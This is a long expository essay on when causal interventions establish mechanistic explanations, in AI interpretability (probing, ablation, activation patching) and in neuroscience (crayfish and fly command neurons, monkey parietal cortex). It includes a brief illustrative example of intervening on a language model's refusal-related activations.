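# When a mechanistic explanation of neural computation is good enough: causal standards in neuroscience and AI interpretability

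## What a mechanistic explanation must show

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour of a system by naming the system's parts, stating what each part does, and describing how the parts are organised to produce the behaviour. Biologists explain digestion and muscle contraction this way. Neuroscientists look for the same kind of explanation in the brain, and AI interpretability researchers now look for it in artificial neural networks, to understand how the networks arrive at their outputs. Both groups rely on intervention, changing a part from outside so that they can trace any later difference in behaviour to that part. Researchers in both fields still dispute how much such experiments establish.

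The roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when touched on the head. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) outline the explanation in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Sensory neurons, including one called ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons pass the signal to motor neurons, and these make the muscles contract. In the philosophers' view, a mechanism is always *for* something the worm does, such as backing away, and there is no mechanism of the worm itself. Anyone offering an explanation therefore has to say first which behaviour it covers.

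A mechanistic explanation must identify both the parts of a system and the rules by which they interact. Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, points out that an inventory of neurons and synapses leaves out the rules, while a computational model with no link to actual neurons leaves out whatever carries them out. The complete formula for an artificial network is available from the start, but Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, note that writing it down would not explain why the network behaves as it does in a particular context.

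An artificial neural network is a long calculation divided into layers. Each layer contains many units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. The input is *a*⁰ = *x*, each later layer is *a*ˡ = *f*ˡ(*a*ˡ⁻¹), and the last layer is the output. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the training data. Most language models, which predict the next piece of a text, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Unlike with a living brain, researchers can read every activation, overwrite any of them and run the same input again as often as they like.

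### Four claims about a part

The claim that part of a network "handles" a behaviour could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: the part contains information about the behaviour, it affects the behaviour, it performs a particular operation, or it belongs to a set of parts that jointly produce the behaviour.

The easiest thing to show is that a network's activity contains some information. A researcher records the activity and trains a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from it. A successful probe proves that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. In van Bree's example, a speedometer's pointer predicts a car's speed very well but does not drive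 the car.

To show that a part makes a difference, researchers intervene on it. They may ablate it by removing or overwriting its activity; in animals, this is called a lesion if permanent and an inactivation if temporary. If the behaviour fails or worsens, the part was necessary under the conditions tested, provided the intervention did not change the behaviour by disturbing something else (an off-target effect). Even then, the result does not show which operation the part performs. It might add, compare, store, or just keep its neighbours running. Van Bree therefore places most causal work in cognitive neuroscience at a stage before mechanism, since it identifies where and when the mechanism operates but not how its parts interact to compute. That standard is strict, but it separates locating a mechanism from explaining how it works, both of which are often called "mechanism".

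### Three senses of "sufficient"

The word "sufficient" is similarly ambiguous. *Inducing sufficiency* means that switching a part on produces the behaviour while the rest of the system is intact. *Reproducing sufficiency* means that a set of parts still produces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. *Explanatory sufficiency* means that the evidence establishes the stated mechanism and rules out the relevant rivals.

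*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a single unit in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Activation patching means replacing a part's activity on one input with its activity on another and observing the output. Patching the unit's activation from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on random words makes the network output "Prize". The unit has inducing sufficiency, but only because the patched activation already reflects both words and the head's copying.

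To test for reproducing sufficiency, researchers instead give the network "Nobel Peace" and overwrite everything outside a proposed circuit, a subset of parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour, with activations from random words. The unit alone is not enough in this test, and the head and both words must also stay intact. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely its output in this condition matches that of the whole network. Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient to restore" for patching a working activation into a failing run and "necessary to maintain" for the reverse, and they warn that neither result implies the other. Even a perfectly faithful circuit can lack explanatory sufficiency, since researchers may be wrong about what its parts compute.

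### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, named the scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy.

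*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the levels using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Here *h* is the activations in one layer and *y* is the outcome, refusal or compliance.

- **Association.** Knowing *h* changes the probability of refusal: *p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*). A researcher may conclude that refusal is readable from this layer, and no more.
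- **Intervention.** The researcher overwrites *h* with a chosen value *h′* and compares *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h′*)) with the ordinary rate. A difference shows that changing this layer changes refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.
- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt the model gave a harmful answer. Would it have refused if *h* had been different and everything else had stayed as it was?

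An experimenter cannot repeat the exact same trial in an animal, only run a similar one. An artificial network can run the identical prompt again with one activation changed, so Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls counterfactuals easy to obtain there. Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, are more cautious because the answer to a counterfactual question depends on what the researcher holds fixed. The two positions are compatible, since rerunning a prompt shows what a given edit would have done, but not whether the edited activations represent "refusal" or something that usually accompanies it.

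Even a question at the right level may have no unique answer. A causal question's answer is identified if the evidence and stated assumptions leave only one answer, or one class of equivalent answers. Bareinboim (2025) describes identification as whether one can compute the quantity of interest from the assumptions and the data. Suppose we know only that *h* predicts refusal. *h* might drive refusal, or an earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary and drive both *h* and refusal by separate routes. Recordings fit both explanations equally well, so they do not identify the effect of *h*. Overwriting *h* would distinguish between them. But if every harmful prompt in the experiment is also rude, swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts cannot reveal whether *h* carries harmfulness or rudeness, so the experiment also needs harmful prompts that are polite.

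Interpretability papers often claim more than their causal evidence supports. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use out of habit, so it reflects loose wording more than false findings.

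### Which parts belong to the mechanism

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability for deciding which parts of an animal belong to the mechanism behind a behaviour. A part's activity counts as a component of the mechanism if changing that activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity. For example, silencing the neuron ALML impairs the worm's retreat, and making the worm retreat by tapping it causes ALML to fire. If neither manipulation works, the part is irrelevant, but if only one does, the test doesn't settle whether the part is a component.

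The requirement to test in both directions helps exclude changes that accompany a task without contributing to it. Brain scanners detect a rise in blood flow in areas that are active during a task. Craver argued that preventing this rise would not stop the person performing the task, so the rise is not part of the mechanism.

The test faces a logical objection. It uses the philosopher James Woodward's idea of intervention, which requires that an intervention on a cause change the effect only through that cause. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) argues that no intervention on a whole can meet this condition with respect to its own parts. When a *Mimosa* plant folds its leaves, for example, certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The folding consists of those changes, so whatever makes the plant fold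 changes the cells directly rather than through the folding. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed, because it changes more than one thing at once. A drug that spills into neighbouring tissue is also fat-handed, and a better drug could fix that, but no better technique can fix a problem that comes from the relation between whole and part.

Craver, Glennan and Povich reply that experimenters never intervene on the whole. Tapping the worm sets a starting condition, and the researcher then measures the part and, later, the movement. They treat a behaviour as a process running from an input to an output, and a component as something that lies causally between them. They count four findings as jointly enough to establish that a part is a component: inhibiting the part alters the output; stimulating it produces the output; supplying the normal input activates it while the output occurs;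 and the part's activity is of the same kind and in an overlapping range throughout. The last requirement excludes a case in which a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts but the experimenter drives it with a steady train of 80 spikes per second, because the two kinds of activation may be unrelated.

This solves the fat-handedness problem, but Baumgartner and Casini (2025) observe in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* that the new criterion gives no grounds for ruling any part out. They also construct a case in which a part satisfies all four conditions although no influence travels from input to output through it. The part responds to the input in one background state and affects the output only in others, so experiments run in different states can together suggest a pathway that doesn't operate in any of them. They propose holding the background fixed, blocking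 the alternative route and then varying the input. In practice, a neuron recorded in an alert animal and stimulated in an anaesthetised one could pass the test even if it carries no influence from input to output in either state.

Craver and colleagues concede that their criterion misses some genuine components. For example, removing one of a person's two kidneys may leave the salt balance of the blood unchanged. A bicycle needs its bottom bracket, which holds the pedal spindle in place, but no one can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket.

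### A or B, with a supply unit

Both difficulties appear in a network of four units. The output unit fires if A or B fires, but only while a third unit, C, is active. In logical notation, output = C and (A or B). A and B both fire when the input is present and are silent when it is absent. C is always active.

| Intervention | Input | Output unit | Tempting conclusion | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
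| None | Present | Fires | – | – |
| Ablate A | Present | Fires | A plays no part | No |
| Ablate B | Present | Fires | B plays no part | No |
| Ablate C | Present | Silent | C computes the output | No |
| Ablate A and B | Present | Silent | The output needs at least one of A and B | Yes |
| None | Absent | Silent | – | – |
| Stimulate A | Absent | Fires | A can drive the output | Yes |
| Stimulate B | Absent | Fires | B can drive the output | Yes |
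| Stimulate C | Absent | Silent | C cannot drive the output by itself | Yes |

A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that C is the mechanism and that A and B are bystanders, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. A and B are a case of overdetermination, in which either cause is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing. Mueller gives the example of two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, where the bottle would still break if only one of them had thrown.

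More single ablations would not help. Write 1 for an active unit and 0 for a silent one, and leave C on. The true rule is output = 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B). Under a rival rule, output = 1, the output fires whatever A and B do. The two rules differ by (1 − A)(1 − B), which is zero unless both A and B are off. Single ablations never turn both off, so the two rules give the same results however often one repeats the experiment.

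Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, prove a general version for activation patching. When one part feeds the next through a straight-line relationship, patching one site at a time cannot detect certain interactions. Among rules expressible as cubic polynomials, these undetectable interactions take up 30.0% of the dimensions with two sites and 71.4% with five. In 185 runs on three real language models, single-site patching always detected some of the predicted interaction, but in 171 of those runs, patching both sites together made it more than ten times as visible, in mean square. Even a visible interaction can still be small. For one pair of attention heads in the small language model GPT-2, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

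Patching in both directions helps find both A and B. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that overwriting activations in a working run finds all the inputs to an "and" gate but not all the inputs to an "or" gate, and that the reverse is true of restoring activations in a failing run. They also explain that a faithful circuit can mislead because it may not be complete, meaning that it may not include every part that contributes. Since C reproduces the output with either A or B, a search for the smallest faithful circuit will drop one of the two. Testing every combination is impractical in a large network, since even 30 parts have more than a billion subsets. Mueller recommends both ablating active parts and injecting activity into silent ones.

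Every entry in the table is also consistent with compensation, in which B is normally silent and takes over only when A is lost. Recording B in the intact network would distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters less in language models than the toy example suggests, because replacement is often partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup parts made up about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% for an ablation to reveal. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of strict overdetermination in a large language model, where the contributions of several parts more often add up.

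C is necessary, but its activity is the same whether the input is present or absent, so it cannot carry information about the input. Oxygen plays the same role in a forest fire started by a match. Philosophers disagree about whether such standing conditions belong to the mechanism. Craver and colleagues count the bicycle's bracket as part of the mechanism; Baumgartner and Casini reply that, without some further restriction, gravity would count too. Either way, C does not compute "A or B", which researchers can discover by recording C while varying the input, but not by a lesion study.

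Evidence that A and B matter, or even that they are interchangeable, also does not show which computation the output unit performs. The unit might fire when either A or B is fully active, or it might add their activity and fire when the total reaches 1. These two rules always give the same output if A and B can only be on or off. If both are stimulated at half strength, however, only the addition rule makes the output unit fire, because the sum reaches 1 but neither A nor B is fully active.

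No single type of experiment closes all these gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes strong evidence for a circuit as a pattern: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Even this list needs care, since ablating A alone destroys nothing. Nor is explanation all or nothing. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, recommend asking how much explanatory information a model conveys about a stated phenomenon; a model may get the order of the processing stages right and say nothing accurate about what happens in each. For any proposed mechanism, in a crayfish or in a language model, four questions follow:

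- What exactly did the researchers claim: presence, a difference, an operation, or a set of parts that jointly produce the behaviour?
- What did they change, and under what conditions?
- Which rival causes and rival computations did the results exclude?
- What remained unexplained?

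## Command neurons in crayfish and flies

The "necessary and sufficient" test in neuroscience grew out of work on single nerve cells in crayfish. In 1938 the physiologist C. A. G. Wiersma partly dissected crayfish, separated the four giant fibres that run along the nerve cord, and stimulated them one at a time. In *The giant escape neurons of crayfish*, Herberholz (2022) recounts that one pulse in any of the four triggered an all-or-none tail flex. In 1964 Wiersma and Ikeda described other crayfish neurons that altered the beating of the swimmerets, the small limbs under the abdomen. In *Excitation and habituation of crayfish escape*, Edwards traces the term "command neuron" to that work.

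*Release of Coordinated Behavior in Crayfish by Single Central Neurons* (1966) showed that a single neuron could set the posture of the abdomen. Because an electrode can excite neighbouring cells by accident, the study stimulated and recorded from the same neuron at two separate points to confirm that the effect came from one cell. Several neurons could each make the abdomen flex, and each produced a different shape. Stimulating a neuron therefore showed that it could drive a movement, but not that the animal normally relied on it.

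By the 1970s many researchers applied the term to any neuron that evoked a response when stimulated. Irving Kupfermann and Klaudiusz Weiss had been studying a large neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that looked like an ideal candidate. Stimulating it never produced a behaviour, they recalled in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* (1990); it only modified what other neurons were already doing. Other researchers were nevertheless calling equivalent cells in related species command neurons. In *The command neuron concept* (1978), the two proposed that a command neuron must be both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour, and they set out three steps for testing this:

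1. Record how the neuron fires while a stimulus is present and the animal performs the behaviour.
2. Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer elicits the response.
3. Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour follows.

The third step is stricter than the methods most later experiments have used to test whether activating a neuron is sufficient to produce a behaviour. A neuron would fail if it produced the behaviour only when driven far beyond its usual rate, or if it produced only half of the behaviour.

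Kupfermann and Weiss also defined a "command system", a group of neurons that pass the tests together but not individually. A member that elicits part of the behaviour when fired in its normal pattern is a "command element". A member that elicits nothing alone but alters what the others produce is a "modulatory element". Units A and B in the four-unit network above would pass as a pair, although removing only one of them changes nothing.

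### The crayfish tail-flip

The lateral giants, two of Wiersma's four fibres, come close to meeting the definition. Each is a chain of cells joined by electrical connections. Sensory hairs on the tail and abdomen excite sensory neurons, which excite the lateral giants directly and through intermediate neurons. The lateral giants then excite motor neurons that bend the abdomen, and the animal pitches upward and forward, away from whatever touched it. The other two fibres, the medial giants, respond to threats at the head end and send the animal straight backward.

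Because a lateral giant responds most strongly when its inputs arrive together, it reacts to sudden contact rather than gradual pressure. In *The organization of escape behaviour in the crayfish*, Wine and Krasne (1972) tapped or slowly squeezed a segment of the abdomen in five restrained animals. They adjusted the taps so that both stimuli provoked tail-flips about equally often, in 58% and 54% of trials. Spikes, the electrical pulses by which neurons signal, occurred in the giant fibres with 97% of the responses to taps but only 10% of the responses to squeezes. In freely moving crayfish, taps to the abdomen produced 88 escapes, of which 81 involved the lateral giants and seven involved no giant fibre.

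Crayfish can also escape using a non-giant circuit. It takes roughly 200 milliseconds to start a tail-flip, compared with about four for the giant fibres, but it lets the animal vary its direction. Biologists know much less about this circuit than about the lateral giants, whose connections they have traced almost completely from the sensory hairs to the muscles.

There is strong evidence that firing a giant fibre is sufficient to cause a tail-flip. Wiersma showed that a single spike was enough, and Wine and Krasne found that natural stimuli often evoke a burst of up to four, so the artificial stimulus was no stronger than the natural one. Wiersma also found that cutting the nerve roots that carry the giant motor neurons' fibres prevented the tail-flip, which identified the route from the giant fibres to the muscles. In 1981, Olson and Krasne tested whether the lateral giants were necessary.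 When they used electric current to keep these neurons from firing, the stimulus no longer produced the fast tail-flip.

Whether the lateral giants count as necessary depends on how one describes the behaviour. A squeezed crayfish can tail-flip without them, but they are necessary for the fast, upward tail-flip that follows a sudden tap on the abdomen. The description could therefore be chosen to suit the result, and Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, quotes a complaint by DiDomenico and Eaton that the command neuron experiment lets "virtually any phenomenon" serve as the behaviour. In the crayfish, the division has independent support because the fast and slow forms differ in their triggers, timing and trajectory. They also differ in how often they succeed. When dragonfly nymphs attacked young crayfish, the crayfish escaped 44–50% of attacks that triggered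 a giant-fibre tail-flip and 20% of those that triggered a non-giant one. Further non-giant flips after capture raised the overall escape rate to about 80%.

### Silencing the giant fibres of flies

Fruit flies also have a pair of giant fibres, which run from the brain to the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Chai, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter-duration escapes driven by Drosophila giant interneurons promote survival during predation*, silenced these fibres by genetically adding a potassium channel that prevents the cells from firing. They showed each fly a dark object that appeared to rush towards it. Fewer silenced flies than control flies took off. Silencing almost eliminated take-offs lasting less than 7 milliseconds but left the longer ones. Weaker silencing reduced the short take-offs less, as one would expect if the giant fibres drive them.

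In the experiments by Chai and colleagues, the giant fibres shortened a fly's take-off by switching it to a quicker but less stable sequence of movements. Biologists had supposed that giant fibres help an animal react sooner, because thick nerve fibres carry signals quickly, but the experiments found no significant difference in how long the flies took to begin raising their wings. When the object approached fast, control flies left the ground sooner although they had not started sooner. An experimenter who recorded only whether a fly took off would have found a lower rate and missed the effect on the speed of take-off.

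The difference affects whether flies survive attacks by predators. The researchers put 100 flies with silenced giant fibres and 100 control flies in a chamber with ten wild damselflies for eight hours, and the damselflies ate more of the silenced flies. In separate films of individual attacks, silenced flies escaped about half as often as controls, though the films captured only 31 attacks. Permanent silencing gives other neurons time to compensate, so these experiments may understate what the giant fibres normally do.

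### Neurons that recruit other neurons

About 1,300 descending neurons connect a fly's brain to its ventral nerve cord. Switching on one pair can make the fly walk, groom or lay eggs. Researchers call such cells "command-like" because they pass the activation test but not the removal test. *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* (Braun, Hurtak and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether these neurons drive behaviour by themselves or by activating others.

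The team used optogenetics, genetically adding light-sensitive channels to chosen neurons so that they could control those neurons with light. They aimed a laser at the fly's neck, where the fibres of these neurons pass, while a microscope recorded other descending neurons, which carried a protein that brightens when a cell is active. When the team stimulated each of three sets of neurons (DNp09, aDN2 and MDN), many other descending neurons became active. Control flies, whose descending neurons lacked the light-sensitive channel, showed no pronounced response. DNp09 activated the other neurons most strongly and MDN most weakly.

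Direct connections between descending neurons could explain this recruitment. In the fly connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the connections between them, all three sets connect directly to other descending neurons, and the sets that recruited more neurons have more of these partners. DNp09 still recruited other neurons after the researchers cut into the nerve cord, so the signal did not have to travel down the cord and back up to the brain.

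Recordings and wiring data could not show whether the behaviours depended on the recruited neurons, so the team decapitated the flies and sealed their necks. A headless fly can survive and move for hours. Light can still excite the severed fibres that run into its nerve cord, but those fibres can no longer activate other neurons in the brain.

| Neurons stimulated | Direct partners among descending neurons | Intact fly | Headless fly |
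|---|---|---|---|
| DNp09 | 32 | Walks forward | Contracts its abdomen but does not walk |
| aDN2 | 23 | Grooms its antennae | Moves its front legs towards its neck but does not groom |
| MDN | 14 | Walks backward | Walks backward |

All three sets have inducing sufficiency in an intact fly. Decapitation comes closer to testing reproducing sufficiency, though it leaves the nerve cord in place. Together with the nerve cord, MDN can produce backward walking, but DNp09 cannot produce forward walking.

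Braun and colleagues then used the connectome to predict which of nine more sets of neurons would still drive their behaviour in headless flies. They expected neurons with few partners to do so and neurons with many partners to fail. The results matched these predictions. DNb02, which connects to 20 other descending neurons, made intact flies turn but made headless flies only flex their front legs. DNg14, which connects to none, made the abdomen dip and vibrate in both intact and headless flies. The fly's giant fibres also fit the pattern, since they have only three or four partners each and earlier experiments had found that they still drive escape in headless flies.

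But decapitation removes far more than the recruited neurons. MDN's success shows that a headless fly can still walk, but forward walking might depend on some other signal from the brain. Neurons with few partners also mostly drive simple actions, such as curling the abdomen, and the more complex actions driven by neurons with many partners might need the brain for reasons unrelated to recruitment. A more selective experiment would silence only the recruited neurons. The team tried this with light, but the method could reach only some of the descending neurons, and it made the flies groom even when the light was dim. The successful predictions make recruitment the most likely explanation, but they do not prove that these particular neurons are necessary.

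Optogenetic stimulation with steady laser light is unlikely to reproduce the normal firing pattern that Kupfermann and Weiss required, so Braun and colleagues compared each fly's neural activity under stimulation with its activity during the corresponding natural behaviour. The two were largely alike for backward walking. For forward walking, most of the recruited neurons behaved similarly in both conditions, but stimulating DNp09 also strongly activated a small group that stayed silent when the fly walked spontaneously.

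Bernard (2020), in *Optogenetics*, lists further ways to misread such experiments. Light can excite a cell so strongly that it stops firing, in which case an effect that seems to come from the cell's activity comes from its silence. Inhibited cells may all fire together when the light goes off. Light also warms tissue, and shining it on animals without the channel does not rule out an effect that needs both warmth and the cell's activity. Warming alone is unlikely to explain the headless result, because the researchers stimulated the same flies before and after decapitation.

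### What "sufficient" leaves out

In logic, P is sufficient for Q if Q holds whenever P does. For example, being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried (Grace Lindsay, *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited...*, The Transmitter). No neuron is sufficient for a movement in this sense, since the animal also needs working muscles. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, propose replacing "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", though they would prefer researchers to spell out the limits of each experiment. Nature's editorial on their article, *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018), estimated that some 3,500 papers a year use the older phrase.

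"Inducing" is a clear improvement because it describes what the experimenter did, but "indispensable" helps less. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argue that the strict definition has wrongly discredited command neurons, and the editorial gives the example of the Mauthner cell, which triggers a fast escape in fish. However, fish, like crayfish, have parallel escape circuits, so the cell may be dispensable for escape under either wording. Specifying the form of escape would do more to settle the cell's role.

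Gomez-Marin objects more broadly that even a flawless experiment of this kind shows only that the behaviour depends on the neuron, and he thinks neuroscientists too readily treat that dependence as an explanation. Research on the lateral giants supports his view. Stimulating and silencing them showed that they matter, but researchers had to trace their connections and discover that they respond to simultaneous inputs to explain why a tap triggers the fast escape and a squeeze usually doesn't.

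A common defence of sufficiency claims is that everyone takes the background conditions for granted. In an example that Gomez-Marin quotes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, people say that turning a switch made the lights go on, without mentioning the other conditions that had to hold. Lindsay argues that sufficiency is always conditional. She accepts that a need for lungs or vocal cords may be too obvious to state, but thinks the defence is weaker deeper in the brain, where chemicals called neuromodulators can change how a circuit works and experimenters rarely know what state the circuit is in.

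A causal claim about a neuron can reasonably leave out the background if the background stays the same across the situations the claim covers and plays no part in what the claim attributes to the neuron. Claims about the lateral giants meet both conditions fairly well. Only a few connections separate the giants from the muscles, and Herberholz states that if the giants fire, the animal will tail-flip. The animal's state mostly affects whether a touch makes them fire. Restraining a crayfish raises their threshold. The neuromodulator serotonin weakens their response to touch in a crayfish that has lost fights for dominance and strengthens it in one that has won. "A spike in the lateral giant produces a tail-flip" therefore needs fewer qualifications than "a tap produces a tail-flip".

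The defence probably fails for DNp09. To produce walking, DNp09 needs an intact brain as well as working legs, and the brain contains the neurons that DNp09 recruits. These neurons become active with the behaviour, unlike unit C in the four-unit network, which stays on whatever the input. Different command-like neurons also recruit different groups of them. If the recruited neurons help to coordinate the legs, as the results from headless flies suggest, they belong in the explanation of walking, and "DNp09 is sufficient for forward walking" leaves them out.

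## Parietal cortex in monkeys' decisions

A monkey that studies a display for a second before choosing relies on many brain areas at once, and nobody has mapped them as fully as the crayfish's escape circuit. From the mid-1990s, researchers thought one such choice took shape in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a strip of cortex towards the back of the brain. Activity there rises as a monkey decides, and many took this rise to be the decision process itself. Researchers later tested this idea by stimulating or silencing LIP, and their results seemed to conflict.

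### The moving-dots task

In the standard task, a monkey watches a patch of dots. Some move together, for example to the left or right, while the rest move at random. The task is harder when the motion coherence, the share of dots that move together, is lower. The monkey reports the direction with a saccade, a rapid eye movement, to one of two targets. At zero coherence neither answer is right, but the monkey still has to choose, so researchers can relate its choices to neural activity without any real difference in the evidence.

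Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to the motion. They fire faster the more dots move in their preferred direction, and the rate stays roughly flat while the dots are visible. LIP receives signals from MT. *Motion perception* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1996) describes the first recordings from LIP during the task, and *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* (Huk and Meister, 2012) reviews the many that followed. Each LIP neuron responds to targets in one region of space, its response field. Its firing, unlike that of MT neurons, ramps up before the monkey chooses the target in the response field and down before the monkey chooses the other one. The ramps are steeper when coherence is higher. If the monkey may answer whenever it is ready, they last about as long as it deliberates and reach the same level just before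 the saccade.

This closely resembles the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists had developed to explain the speed and accuracy of choices. The model keeps a running total, *V*, of the evidence:

*V*(*t* + 1) = *V*(*t*) + *kC* + noise

Here *C* is the coherence, positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward, and *k* is a constant. The decision is "right" when *V* reaches an upper bound and "left" when it reaches a lower one. Strong motion drives *V* to the correct bound quickly. When motion is weak, noise has more influence on *V*, so decisions are slower and less accurate. If LIP firing is *V*, then LIP neurons accumulate evidence.

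Huk and Meister object that a neural correlate does not reveal a computation. Neurons that add up the evidence would ramp, but so would neurons that receive the total from elsewhere, or that prepare whichever eye movement the total currently favours. Recordings alone could not distinguish these possibilities.

### Stimulating LIP

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) passed current through clusters of LIP neurons with overlapping response fields while monkeys judged which way the dots were moving. The monkeys chose the target in those fields slightly more often. Their response times also changed, by about the amount expected if the current had altered the running total of evidence.

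As in the crayfish, stimulation could not show that the animals normally depend on these neurons. Current can also travel along nerve fibres and excite connected areas, so the effect may not have come from LIP alone.

### Silencing LIP and MT

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, recorded from MT and LIP in two monkeys and then silenced each area in separate sessions. They measured choice probability, which is how reliably one neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is identical. LIP neurons predicted choices much better than MT neurons, averaging 0.70 compared with 0.54, where chance is 0.5.

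Silencing could affect choices in two ways, which researchers separate by fitting a curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*s*))

In this formula, *s* is the strength of motion towards one target and *p* is the probability of choosing that target. *β*₁ is the monkey's sensitivity, or how closely its choices follow the motion, and *β*₀ is its bias towards that target regardless of the motion. LIP in each hemisphere mainly represents the opposite side of space. Silencing LIP in the right hemisphere should therefore mainly bias a monkey against the left target, because LIP in the left hemisphere still carries the motion evidence.

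Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing for hours, and confirmed with electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, sensitivity fell by 68.5%. It returned to normal when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, which rules out drowsiness or general confusion as the cause. LIP's activity best predicted the choice, but in 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by only 3.7%, a change that chance could easily explain, and no bias appeared.

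The drug did affect behaviour in another task, in which the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward. They chose the target on the affected side about 9% less often. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, found larger effects in a similar test, where silencing LIP reduced choices of the affected side by 23–36% when monkeys answered with their eyes and by 11–12% when they answered with a hand. LIP thus influences which target a monkey picks when the monkey has no evidence to weigh.

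Katz and colleagues also looked for signs of compensation. Performance did not drift over the trials of a session or from one session to the next. In six further sessions they put both targets on the affected side, so that the other hemisphere could contribute less, and again saw no clear change. They concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for computing the decision and may be feedback from elsewhere, but allowed that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that can support the decision without it.

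A null result like this limits how large the effect could be. A rough calculation from the reported test statistic gives about 9% as the largest loss of sensitivity consistent with the data, far below the loss from silencing MT. But this limit applies to the effect of removing part of LIP, which can be small even if LIP normally contributes a good deal to the decision. Removing unit A from the four-unit network also had no effect, because B was enough.

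### Silencing more of LIP

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that earlier studies had silenced too little of LIP and averaged over too many trials. Researchers associate accumulating evidence with neurons that keep firing while a monkey remembers where to look. The team first mapped these neurons, which covered 6–10 mm of cortex from front to back, and then silenced about 1.5 times the volume that Katz and colleagues had.

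Two of the four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first, with gaps as short as 27 milliseconds. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the team used a chemogenetic method, in which a virus made LIP neurons produce a receptor that dampens their firing when the drug clozapine reaches it. The two methods have different side effects, so an effect common to both is more likely to come from the loss of LIP activity.

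In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often than before. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and was almost gone by trial 500, although LIP was still inactivated. In the monkeys that received muscimol, the bias also shrank from one session to the next. With clozapine, it depended strongly on the dose, which may have hidden any similar decline across sessions.

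The team traced recovery within sessions using only sessions that began with a significant bias. This selection exaggerates the decline in bias, because chance contributes to some large early biases and later trials would look more normal anyway, but it probably does not explain the whole decline. At the start of these sessions, the monkeys were right on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80–100% for the other side, and the gap closed gradually.

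The monkeys' recovery was specific to the practised task. At the end of sessions, the researchers offered two of the monkeys pieces of fruit on the left and right at once, and both still strongly preferred the fruit on the unaffected side. This specificity suggests that other neurons had taken over LIP's role in the task.

### Why the two studies disagree

Jeurissen and colleagues' explanation is that Katz and colleagues silenced only some of the relevant neurons, so the rest compensated at once or the bias was too small to detect. In one session that seems to support this, a monkey given 8 microlitres of muscimol instead of the usual 20 showed no bias. Katz and colleagues had used a similar amount, 7.4 microlitres on average. But the session was the monkey's fourth, and its bias had already been shrinking.

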